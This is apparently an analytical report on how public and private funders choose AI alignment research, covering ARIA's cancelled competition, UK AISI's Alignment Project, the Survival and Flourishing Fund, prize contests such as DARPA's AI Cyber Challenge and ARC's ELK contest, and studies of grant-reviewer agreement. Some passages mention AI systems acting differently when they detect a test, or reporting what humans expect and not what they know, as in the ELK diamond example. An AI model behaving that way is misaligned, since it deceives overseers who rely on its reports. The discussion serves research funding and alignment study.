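A more basic objection is that the £18 million would have paid for both new abilities and a secure organisation with a public-spirited board to control them. Commercial progress supplies the abilities without the board. ARIA gave the best reply when it changed the applications area, which is that one well-governed non-profit can't keep these abilities out of the wrong hands if similar models are openly available anyway. That reply is convincing about misuse, but weaker for a government that also wants a team outside the big AI companies with the skill to develop advanced models safely.

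ARIA was probably right to stop, but it could have treated the applicants much better at little cost. It could have asked them to send only their forecasts and measurements, and paid the unfunded teams something for their time. Ten payments of £20,000 would have cost about 1% of the award.

The dependence on one outlook is harder to fix. Dalrymple's views determined what ARIA would fund and, when they changed, what it would stop funding. His account of the decision mentions only ARIA's own staff, not Yoshua Bengio, whom ARIA had named in April as the program's scientific director and who was due to advise the funded teams. Ammann came from Dalrymple's team. Fisher, who took over from Gur in February 2026 and must approve the choice of projects, is a specialist in formal methods who made her name with HACMS. She is unusually well qualified to spot a weak project in this area but unlikely to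 doubt the whole approach. A researcher who thinks that mathematical proof is the wrong route to safe AI would have had little chance of changing the program's direction.

The program manager model at least lets everyone see what the funder is betting on. ARIA published both versions of the thesis, so critics can challenge its assumptions, whereas panel members may never write down the assumptions they share. A government with enough money could also hire two managers who disagree about alignment and give each a program.

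### What checks a director?

ARIA regards the freedom to stop projects as part of its purpose. Matt Clifford, then its chair, wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that directors need to be able to stop projects and redirect money, which he called "the essence of good stewardship of public money". He resigned in September 2026 over a role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The law that created ARIA lets it give particular weight to large potential benefits even when the risk of failure is high. ARIA also doesn't try to spend its whole budget. In the year to March 2026 it spent £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed, so its directors had less reason to continue a doubtful project just to use up the money.

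ARIA's formal checks begin before a director has any projects, when its executives decide whether the program meets their minimum standards for approval. When the director chooses projects, ARIA's leadership approves the outside reviewers, and the process ends with a selection meeting and the chief executive's approval. Directors must recuse themselves from any decision in which they have a real or apparent conflict of interest. In those cases, they do not see the proposal, and another director leads its evaluation.

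Once a program is running, research teams report every quarter. In 2025–26 ARIA added an annual review of whether each program still addresses the most pressing scientific questions. The board met four times that year, and a separate committee advises on ethics. The agency's internal auditors, Forvis Mazars, gave its controls for monitoring programs the highest of four ratings and asked for one low-priority improvement. Such an audit can show that a director's program gets regular scrutiny, but not whether the director is right about where AI is heading.

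These checks are better at preventing a bad award than a hasty cancellation. To give a non-profit £18 million, Dalrymple would have needed outside reviews, a documented case, a formal meeting and Gur's approval. By his account, cancelling took only a conversation and a call. Some difference makes sense, because an agency can reopen a competition more easily than it can recover money already spent. But ARIA seems to worry only about program managers doing too little. Its annual report lists passive management of the portfolio among its top three strategic risks, but not premature cancellation.

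ARIA says it recruited Rowstron, who proposed the cancellation, as chief technology officer partly to strengthen how it assesses and selects programs. In March 2026, nine months after he joined, ARIA moved him to a new post as chief AI scientist. It has been creating another senior role to look after technical standards. Whoever takes that job could ask for one written opinion from outside the agency before a director cancels an open competition. A reviewer who already knew the program could write it in a few days.

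## The case for experts from within the alignment field

ARIA relied on one director's view of where AI was heading. A government can get the same kind of specialist judgement from more people by asking a group of alignment researchers to choose the projects. These researchers know which methods others have tried and which results held up on newer models, so they should notice sooner than outsiders when an applicant is proposing old research under a new name.

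A team might promise to halve a chatbot's rate of harmful answers on a standard test. This measurable target appeals to general reviewers, but an alignment researcher will ask whether the model would behave the same way if it could tell a test from real use. If the team has no way to find out, the project may improve a product without revealing much about alignment.

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a useful project because it looks like something else. Yonatan Kahn, a professor at the University of Toronto, wants to use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI models learn. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists his project among four Canadian ones that joined the Alignment Project. An outsider could easily mistake it for a physics project looking for new funding. But researchers know exactly what went into a simulation,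 so they can check how much of its structure a model has learned. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody knows its true structure. Reviewers still have to judge whether findings from simulated physics will carry over to language models, which takes knowledge of language models.

Insiders can also recruit people who have the right tools but don't know that anyone needs them. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Statisticians have standard methods for estimating the risk of such rare events, but Brooks reports that evaluators of language models seldom use them. Bei Jiang, a researcher at the University of Alberta, will try to apply them. A statistician who doesn't follow alignment research is unlikely to propose such work unprompted, but might respond to a call for proposals that describes the problem.

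The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to write a call like that. Its *Our priority research areas* groups the open questions by discipline, so economists can go straight to theirs. UK AISI explained on the Alignment Forum, a website for specialists, that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". An agency without alignment researchers on staff could hardly have made that judgement. The list also reflected what those researchers worked on. Many questions were about debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person supervise them, and UK AISI admitted that some areas had more detail because its own teams or their collaborators had concentrated on them.

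### Do insiders agree with one another?

If alignment researchers can recognise good work, they should often agree on which proposals are good. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this directly. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each one. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

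The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues needed clear answers for a test of AI models, so they kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agreed with 77% of those.

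These figures give reason to doubt that insiders can rank good proposals reliably, but the researchers had a hard task. One model had written all the proposals, and all were about AI safety, so there were no irrelevant ones to reject. The researchers also had to work fast. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Since no outsiders scored the same proposals, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse. It does suggest that a funder can trust insiders more on clear cases than on close ones, and that insiders shouldn't work alone and in a hurry.

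### How UK AISI planned to choose

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each applicant first sent an expression of interest. In up to 500 words, the applicant could explain what problem the project would solve, why it mattered, how the team would solve it and what was new about the idea. Applicants had another 500 words for their deliverables and timetable and 200 for the budget, and listed up to five relevant publications or other results.

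After checking that applicants were eligible, UK AISI would pass the expressions of interest to its research sponsors, experts who would later advise the shortlisted teams. They would judge each one on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether the project addresses alignment and the applicant understands the problem.
- **Feasibility:** whether the team can do the work with the time and money it wants.
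- **Innovation:** whether the idea goes beyond a small improvement on existing work.
- **Actionability:** whether the project will produce something tangible that others can use.
- **Capacity:** whether the team has the skills, record and resources to deliver.

An application had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A good proposal with a 90% chance of satisfying a sponsor on each criterion would have only a 59% chance of passing all five, assuming the judgements are independent. The rule also works against the uneven proposals that ARIA welcomes, such as a brilliant idea from an unproven team. But when someone at a webinar in August asked which criterion mattered most, UK AISI replied that it would evaluate expressions of interest holistically, so applicants couldn't tell whether one weakness would disqualify them.

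Each shortlisted team would then work with a sponsor on a full proposal for three or four weeks. The sponsor could help narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and adjust the budget. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund has the same arrangement. A sponsor's help may be the best reason to involve insiders, because it can turn a poor project into a good one, whereas a reviewer can only give it a low score. For example, an economist might learn in the first meeting that their model of incentives assumes behaviour that no real AI system shows.

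But a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. UK AISI therefore planned to keep sponsors off the panel that would assess the full proposals, "to avoid advocacy bias", and did not allow them to tell applicants the result. The panel would make recommendations and a selection board would decide. UK AISI also said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the sponsors' first review.

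This separation stops sponsors from voting for their own teams, but the proposals the panel judges still reflect the sponsors' help. A team with an excellent sponsor may submit a better proposal than an equally good team with a busy one. UK AISI wants better research as well as a fair contest, so it can reasonably accept some unfairness.

Each funder in the coalition could also review applications and score them by its own criteria. This suited a mixed group of backers, since a public research body and a venture capitalist might both like a project but want different things from it. Some funders would consider applications from companies, and the investors among them expected a stake in any company they supported. The arrangement also gave an unusual proposal more than one chance, because a project that narrowly missed one funder's standard might meet another's. But it made the decision harder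 to follow, since an applicant could read UK AISI's five criteria without knowing what else a particular funder would want.

### What UK AISI later reported

| Stage | Plan in summer 2025 | Report in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | Sponsors judge them on five criteria and applicants hear by 17 or 18 September | Over 800 received, 101 shortlisted |
| Coaching | Three or four weeks with a sponsor, ending on 15 October | Teams worked with the institute on their theory of change, plan and budget |
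| Assessment | A panel without the sponsors | Expert reviewers |
| Decision | A selection board, with results between 5 and 19 November | A moderation board; 60 grants announced |

The report broadly matches the plan, but the UK AI Security Institute did not say whether the moderation board was the same as the selection board, how long each stage took, or how many sponsors read each application. It announced the grants three months after the last date it had given for notifying applicants, though it may have told the winners privately before then.

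Sponsors appear to have done most of the choosing. Of roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, about 700 (94%) failed before the panel saw them. Some of these must have failed the eligibility checks, but the sponsors probably rejected most of the rest. The panel and the board approved about six in ten of the proposals that reached them.

UK AISI gave the sponsors very little time to review applications. The deadline was just before midnight on 10 September, and applicants were due to hear a week later, which left five working days. Spending half an hour on each of 800 applications would have taken ten people working full-time that week, or twenty if two sponsors read each application. The sponsors could have started on early applications in August, but academics often submit on the last day. Half an hour is still more than the researchers had in the experiment by Baig and colleagues, and many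 of the 800 must have been easy to reject. The difficult cases were probably in the middle, where a specialist from another field had a good idea but explained it badly in 500 words.

UK AISI worked hard to attract researchers who were new to the field, such as mathematicians, but it rejected most of them and gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. An experienced alignment researcher can ask a colleague what went wrong, but a mathematician who is new to the field can't easily do that and may conclude that alignment funders don't want mathematicians.

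The coaching may have made the first cut so severe. If each shortlisted team needed ten hours of a sponsor's time, 101 teams would use about 1,000 hours. For its earlier systemic safety grants, UK AISI used more than 150 outside reviewers for the first cut, and more than a quarter of applicants got through. Outsiders with some knowledge of AI could similarly remove the clearly unsuitable applications here, leaving the institute's own experts more time for the doubtful ones. UK AISI could also shortlist more teams and coach only those new to alignment.

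The later funding also had a large effect. If the full £27 million paid for 60 projects, the average was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 at that average. This estimate is rough because the total includes contributions other than cash, but it suggests that the panel and the board would have had to reject about two-thirds of the shortlist instead of 40%. The extra funding probably allowed UK AISI to support many projects that the panel liked but that it could not otherwise have afforded, though it did not help the 700 that had already been rejected.

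OpenAI gave nearly half of that extra money. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its contribution did not influence selection and only increased how many of the projects already vetted by experts could win grants. That is plausible for the first round, since OpenAI joined publicly in February, months after the first cut. In a later round, OpenAI would be a coalition member from the start, and because the coalition's rules have allowed each funder to apply its own criteria, OpenAI would have to decide whether to do so.

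### Advising and selecting are different jobs

The public associates the Alignment Project with its seven advisers. Besides Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, UK AISI lists the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln; Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science; Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind; and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Their job is to guide the project's direction and research focus.

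An adviser helps set the agenda. For example, an adviser might persuade UK AISI to include cognitive science in the call, which would open the fund to dozens of psychologists. But under the published plan, the adviser could not overturn a sponsor's rejection of a psychologist's expression of interest, because UK AISI assigned that decision to its sponsors and the later ones to the panel and the selection board.

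In February 2026, the UK government made it unclear who had chosen the 60 winners when it announced that the project was "led by" its advisory board. Readers could easily have concluded that Bengio and Goldwasser had picked them. UK AISI's announcement did not name the expert reviewers or the members of the moderation board. A researcher who thinks the fund neglected an important approach therefore knows who was responsible for the agenda but not who decided the awards.

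There are good reasons to separate advising a fund from choosing its projects. Famous researchers have little time and could not read 800 applications in a week. Some also have ties to the fund's backers or to applicants, which matter less if they do not choose the winners. But a government that wants to claim the authority of its advisers should say plainly what they did. If they only commented on the research agenda, their reputations are evidence that the agenda was good, but little evidence that the fund chose good projects.

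The sponsors have a much broader job. According to the plan, they judge the first applications, coach the teams that get through and keep in touch with the winners, typically through monthly calls. A sponsor therefore resembles one of ARIA's Programme Directors, but without a vote on the final selection. This continuity helps UK AISI because the person who follows a project already knows what the team promised and which risks it expected. But if the institute's alignment researchers share a blind spot, it can affect the questions in the call, the shortlist and the advice that every team receives. The independent panel sees only the applications that get through, so it can't correct all the resulting mistakes.

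### Who won, and the second round that did not come

The sponsors do not seem to have funded only people like themselves, since the 60 winning projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are economists who design rules that give people good incentives even when those people have different information. The UK AI Security Institute gave them a grant to apply this work to AI, including the question of what a system should remember and what its makers should have it forget. Economists have had little reason to study forced forgetting before, because an employer can't make a worker forget a conversation.

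Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, and the team will test whether this lets them steer training towards better-behaved models. A reviewer who saw only the mathematics might have mistaken this for ordinary work on efficiency. The team will also test whether a related change speeds up training, which would help anyone building more powerful AI, so the sponsors presumably had to weigh the two benefits.

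The Canadian projects add game theory, statistics and physics. CIFAR will give each one computing power and C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta leads a project on whether developers can trust corrective training to fix a model that starts to misbehave after release, or need more fundamental safeguards.

Selection narrowed the range of countries more than the range of subjects. Applicants came from 42 countries, but the UK government reported winners in only eight. Strong research groups cluster in a few countries, so this doesn't prove the sponsors were unfair. But an initial screening based partly on a team's record will tend to favour places that already have money for research.

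The UK AI Security Institute had forecast a second round in summer 2026, but it later called a similar program unlikely that year and gave no reason. The reason may be that the first round used all the money, since the institute now says it awarded the whole £27 million in that round. In that case, a second round would have needed new contributions from the coalition.

The change matters most to the roughly 700 teams that UK AISI turned away early. The institute had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in future rounds. Some had probably spent weeks learning about alignment for the first time, and a fund that brings people into a field has to give them a reason to stay. A short note explaining why each proposal failed could help keep these researchers interested, and would take much less effort than attracting a new group.

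### Expert recommenders in private funding

Private donors often give insiders more direct control over money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI safety, AI policy and other threats to humanity's future. Twelve recommenders advised him in 2025 and together recommended $34.3 million in grants, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Nine agreed to be named, including Nate Soares, who has worked on alignment for many years, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely.

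Only a small part of the total, $3.6 million, came from a simulated recommender that averaged all the recommenders' estimates equally. Each real recommender estimates how much good an additional dollar to each applicant would do, and the estimate usually falls as the grant grows. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values each recommender's judgement. A computer program uses these estimates to calculate the grants. The recommenders then discuss the results and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

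Under Tallinn's system, one recommender can direct money to a project even if the others would give it nothing. The alignment researcher in the earlier example could therefore fund the proposal they scored 95 out of 100, which fell below a panel's cut-off because three general reviewers gave it 60. In 2025 the fund had three groups of recommenders, called tracks. The Freedom Track recommended about $1 million for PIBBSS, an organisation that brings ideas from biology and the social sciences to the study of AI, while the larger Main Track recommended only $12,000. For MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, the Main Track recommended $289,000 and the other two recommended nothing.

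The recommenders disagreed less than such gaps suggest. The tracks had different aims, and once one recommender has funded most of what an organisation needs, the others have less reason to add money. Still, a system that relied on consensus would probably have cut some of these grants sharply.

A government would find parts of this hard to copy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the track recommended $14 million. Tallinn can spend his own money that way if a group of recommenders impresses him. A minister who announced £4 million for a subject and spent £14 million would have to explain where the other £10 million came from. The process is also not especially quick. The fund says a round takes six to eight months, about as long as the Alignment Project took from opening applications to announcing winners.

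As with the Alignment Project, insiders who get much less attention than the fund's final decision-makers determine most of what those decision-makers see. An applicant normally needs a small early grant, approved by a "speculator" whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. More than 95% of the applications in past rounds had such a grant, although recommenders can occasionally add an applicant themselves.

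But the fund changes its recommenders every round, and warns applicants that the next group may have different opinions. A team rejected one year may therefore find a more sympathetic recommender the next. UK AISI's sponsors are harder to replace, because the institute needs them to coach and monitor projects as well as choose them. It could still give enthusiasts some power at the first cut by letting each sponsor send one proposal to the panel over colleagues' objections. With twenty sponsors, that would add at most twenty proposals to the shortlist, and the panel could still reject them.

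## The case for prizes and challenges

A sponsor who reads 500 words from an unfamiliar mathematician has to guess whether the mathematician can do the work. With an inducement prize, the funder can let anyone try and then judge the results. In a 2022 contest for alignment ideas, one winner of $10,000 asked to remain anonymous and appears in the results only as "P". A government would have to know whom it was paying, but it could find out after judging the work.

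Researchers also tend to know better than any reviewer how close they are to a solution, and those with a promising approach have the most reason to enter. Overconfident people will enter too, but they will pay for their own attempts.

A funder that offers a prize still makes choices, but it makes them when writing the goal and judging the entries. Writing the goal sets the research agenda, and it demands more precision than writing a call for proposals. A grant-maker can interpret a vague call generously later, but a vague prize rule leads to a dispute about who has won, and a careless one lets entrants satisfy the wording without achieving the purpose. If a test can determine the winner, judging is easy once experts have designed the test. Otherwise, experts have to read the entries and may disagree about them, as they do about proposals.

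The funder may also pay for progress that would have happened anyway. If ARIA had offered its £18 million as a prize for the AI abilities it wanted, an AI company might have collected the money for a model it already planned to build.

### When is a prize worth entering?

A competitor who cares only about money will enter if the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the cost of taking part:

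*p* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *c* is the cost.

Suppose 20 equally good teams are considering competing for a £1 million prize, and someone is sure to win. If they all enter, each has a 5% chance, worth £50,000. If the project costs each team £150,000, a team would lose £100,000 on average, so nobody would enter for the money alone. If teams could see how many rivals they had, up to six might enter, because a one-in-six chance is worth about £167,000. If there were also an even chance that nobody would meet the goal, only three could enter without expecting a loss.

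To attract all 20 teams, the funder would have to offer more than £3 million, which is what 20 grants of £150,000 would cost. A prize is therefore not a cheaper way to get the same number of attempts from people who want only money. The funder keeps its money if nobody succeeds, but sensible entrants will allow for that possibility and want a bigger prize. The funder saves mainly on people who enter for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation, and on those who have already done most of the work.

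A company with a finished system might spend only £10,000 adapting it for the contest, so a chance worth £50,000 is attractive. A university group might have to hire a researcher before it receives any money, and few universities would pay for that on a 5% chance. A small non-profit with £200,000 in the bank would risk most of it. Even with a 20% chance of winning, worth £200,000, it would lose its £150,000 four times out of five. It should enter by the formula, but a prudent director would probably refuse. In alignment, a single large prize therefore favours AI companies and a few rich non-profits over academics and small organisations, who need money before they can start.

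The AI Alignment Prize, a small private contest that paid for good recent work on alignment, had this problem. It received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the Alignment Forum's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. *Announcement*, by the organisers Mowshowitz and Slepnev, lists $20,000 in prizes for the last round, including two first prizes of $7,500. That averages $2,000 per entry. One person who did not enter said in the discussion that a winning entry would have taken about a month.

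One of the organisers wrote that people usually won't work for "the mere chance of money" unless the sum is absurdly large. A commenter expected the decline in entries to correct itself, because fewer entries meant better odds for each entrant. With ten entries and four prizes, the odds were already good. The organiser replied that prestige attracted people more than money did, and that the prize lost prestige as entries fell.

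Several commenters thought the prize mostly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway. One observed that all the winners seemed to work on alignment full-time or have enough financial support to concentrate on it. A winner from an earlier round disagreed, because he had developed his idea in his spare time while researching molecules. Another researcher would probably have written an essay much later, or not at all, without the prize. These are only a few people's recollections, but they persuaded the organiser that beginners need steady, gradual rewards more than a competition. One proposal was to deduct from each prize any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. That would direct more of the money to people without funding, though they would still have to cover their own expenses until they won.

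### Paying in stages

A funder can reduce the entrants' risk by paying for early milestones. With the same £1 million and 20 teams, it could first ask each team for a detailed plan, which costs £10,000 to write. The four best plans win £100,000 each, and those teams compete for a final prize of £600,000. Finishing the project costs each finalist another £140,000. A one-in-four chance of the final prize is worth £150,000, slightly more than the remaining cost, and the early prize covers most of that cost in the meantime. Writing a plan is also worthwhile, because a one-in-five chance of becoming a finalist is worth about £22,000.

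The final prize has to be large enough to keep the finalists working. If it were only £400,000, each team's chance of winning would be worth £100,000, and a team that cared only about money would take the first payment and stop.

Awarding a prize in stages also brings back some of the guesswork, because a funder that rewards plans has to forecast who will succeed, as a grant-maker does, although it risks less money on each forecast. It could reward working prototypes instead, but then every team would have to pay for a prototype before it could win any money.

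### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge in stages from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. The contest covered security rather than alignment, but it shows what a government has to do to run a large prize scored by tests. DARPA's *AIxCC* page gives the total prize money as $29.5 million, or roughly £22 million, which is not far below the £27 million that the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects.

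| Stage | How DARPA chose | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Track, March 2024 | Government reviewers assessed companies | $1 million to each of seven companies |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Scores on tests | $2 million to each of the top seven teams |
| Final, August 2025 | Scores on tests | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

DARPA had therefore paid out 71% of the money before the final. The seven small companies received their $1 million to develop their systems, so the reviewers had to judge them on promise. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, reports that the reviewers came from ARPA-H, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a Pentagon research office. At least two of the companies, Shellphish and Trail of Bits, went on to the final, where Trail of Bits came second. Other teams could register for an open track with a five-page technical plan, according to DARPA (2023), but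 they received no prize money unless they reached the final.

The sums were large enough to justify serious work. Forty-two teams entered, so with equal chances each could have expected to win about $536,000 of the $22.5 million available in the semifinal and final. The government and its partners also covered some of the finalists' costs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for the final.

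DARPA did not have to decide which technical approach was best, and the finalists' approaches varied widely. Team Atlanta, which won, combined any technique that contributed something the others didn't. Trail of Bits divided the problem into small steps and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. The fourth-place team used AI to write more than 90% of its code and ran 23 strategies. A cautious review panel might well have rejected that plan in 2023.

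Much of the organisers' judgement went into the scoring rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, a repair earned three to six points and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, with faster submissions earning more. The organisers favoured repairs because they save software developers more time. They also penalised inaccuracy, but only lightly. A team that was right only half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its score for that challenge. Volunteers who maintain free software and are tired of false alarms might have wanted a much harsher penalty.

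The organisers also made mistakes. In the semifinal, a team could score for a repair only if its own system had proved that the flaw existed. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested each team's repairs against the proofs from every team. But they had already eliminated 35 teams, some of which may have been better at repairs than the seven finalists.

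DARPA tried hard to find such problems early. It asked for comments on a draft of the scoring system in December 2023, and by March 2024 it was on the fifth version of the rules, seven months after the first (DARPA, 2024). The finalists had the scoring guide five months before the final and took part in three unscored practice rounds. More than 100 organisations helped run the contest. A government that chooses a prize because it lacks the staff to assess proposals may need just as many experts to design the tests.

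The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 of them (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The commercial language models they used also improved during that year, so not all of the gain was due to the prize. Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their money, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into real infrastructure software.

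The organisers knew the right answers in advance because they had planted the flaws. An alignment funder could similarly train a model to misbehave in a particular way and pay whoever detects the misbehaviour. But the funder would not know whether a method that detects a planted fault would also detect one that arose by itself.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a contest to find a training method that would make an AI system report what it knows. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and no test could settle it. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

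Rewarding the system for correct answers doesn't solve the problem, because the system could learn either to report its own knowledge or to predict what a person would believe and output that. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people can check the truth, so training can't easily distinguish them.

ARC treated the search for a solution as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant could win $5,000 without solving the whole problem, by proposing a method that survived every counterexample ARC had published. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also paid for useful counterexamples and gave retroactive prizes to four people for earlier proposals. David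 Dalrymple, who later became the first director of Safeguarded AI, received $5,000.

ARC awarded prizes at its own discretion and admitted that the rules "aren't fully precise". If it received several similar entries, it could publish their shared idea with a new counterexample, which every later entry then had to overcome as well. The standard could therefore rise during the contest. That suits research, where a known mistake isn't worth repeating, but late entrants in a government competition could fairly complain that they had faced a harder test.

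ARC softened this by offering feedback on rough outlines. Anyone could send one in, and ARC would try to say whether it qualified, needed more work or was on the wrong track. ARC also invited "dumb" questions, because a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute.

ARC quickly judged the first 30 proposals, which came from 25 people, and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000.

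Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and ELK was still unsolved when the contest ended, but the contest paid for promising attempts. It attracted entries because taking part mainly required time to think and write. The average proposal earned about $1,400, so someone who spent 25 hours on one could expect about $56 an hour, which a student might well accept. Few people would have entered if each entry had required £150,000 of experiments.

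ARC's staff wrote the problem, found the counterexamples and judged the entries. They had as much power as the UK AI Security Institute's sponsors, but they used it to judge finished ideas and didn't have to consider entrants' publications. Reading the entries took time, and ARC warned entrants that it might not be able to reply to everyone. Reading them would take longer now, since an AI model can write a hundred plausible proposals in a day. ARC let people submit several entries but paid each person little more than their best one would have earned. A government would probably also need a firm limit on the number of entries per person.

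A contest like this could find people for a grant program to support. The institute could set a few well-defined theoretical problems, invite the roughly 700 teams it rejected early, and offer prizes of £5,000 to £20,000. A mathematician who explained an idea badly in 500 words would get a chance to demonstrate it. The institute could then offer the winners grants for larger projects they could not afford to attempt for a prize.

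## Can anyone tell in advance which proposals will succeed?

Unless a government offers a prize, whoever chooses its projects has to forecast how the research will turn out. Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how people fund, do and judge research, have tested these forecasts in two ways. Some measure reliability, or how much independent reviewers of the same proposal agree. Others measure predictive validity, or how well review scores forecast what the funded research achieves.

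Scores can be reliable without being valid. If every reviewer scored proposals by counting the applicant's past publications, they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would be a poor measure of the idea. Still, scores can't be valid unless they are somewhat reliable. If three reviewers give the same proposal 40, 65 and 90, at least two of them are forecasting badly. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers can predict success comes from medicine, with some from machine learning and very little from alignment.

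### How often do reviewers agree?

In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers score 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had already funded half of them and rejected the rest. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of those decisions, compared with half for a coin toss. Review was therefore much better than chance, but many applicants won or lost because of who happened to read their proposals.

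In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about which applications were better. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they found more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses. A funder could correct for differences in harshness, but these reviewers also disagreed about what the strengths and weaknesses were.

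The finding of no agreement is less damning than it sounds, because the NIH eventually funded all 25 projects. When proposals are almost equally good, reviewers have little difference to agree on. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) used NIH data on the full range of submissions to show that a study limited to the best proposals will often find no agreement, while measured agreement is much higher when weak proposals are included. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites estimates of at least 0.6 for the full range, compared with 0 to 0.5 in seven earlier studies, several of which covered only strong applications.

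Reviewers also seem to find bad proposals easier to recognise than excellent ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers assessing biomedical applications agreed 81–82% of the time on whether to fund the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise did no better.

How much reviewers agree varies a lot between funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings in nine NSF programs and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. Agreement was much higher for the EU's Marie Curie research fellowships and training grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* covers 24,897 proposals and reports high agreement even before the reviewers met. It is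 hard to say what other funders should copy. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They examined factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects they found were small.

Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. An economist and a machine learning researcher may score the same alignment proposal differently because each understands a different part of it. By reading their reasons, a funder might learn that the incentives are well designed but the experiment won't work, which it couldn't learn from their average score.

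### The NeurIPS experiments

The evidence closest to AI comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 and again in 2021, its organisers secretly sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers in 2021.

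A disagreement rate of 23% sounds tolerable, but it includes hundreds of papers that both committees rejected. About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 were ones the other turned down. The organisers also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if chance decided |
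|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
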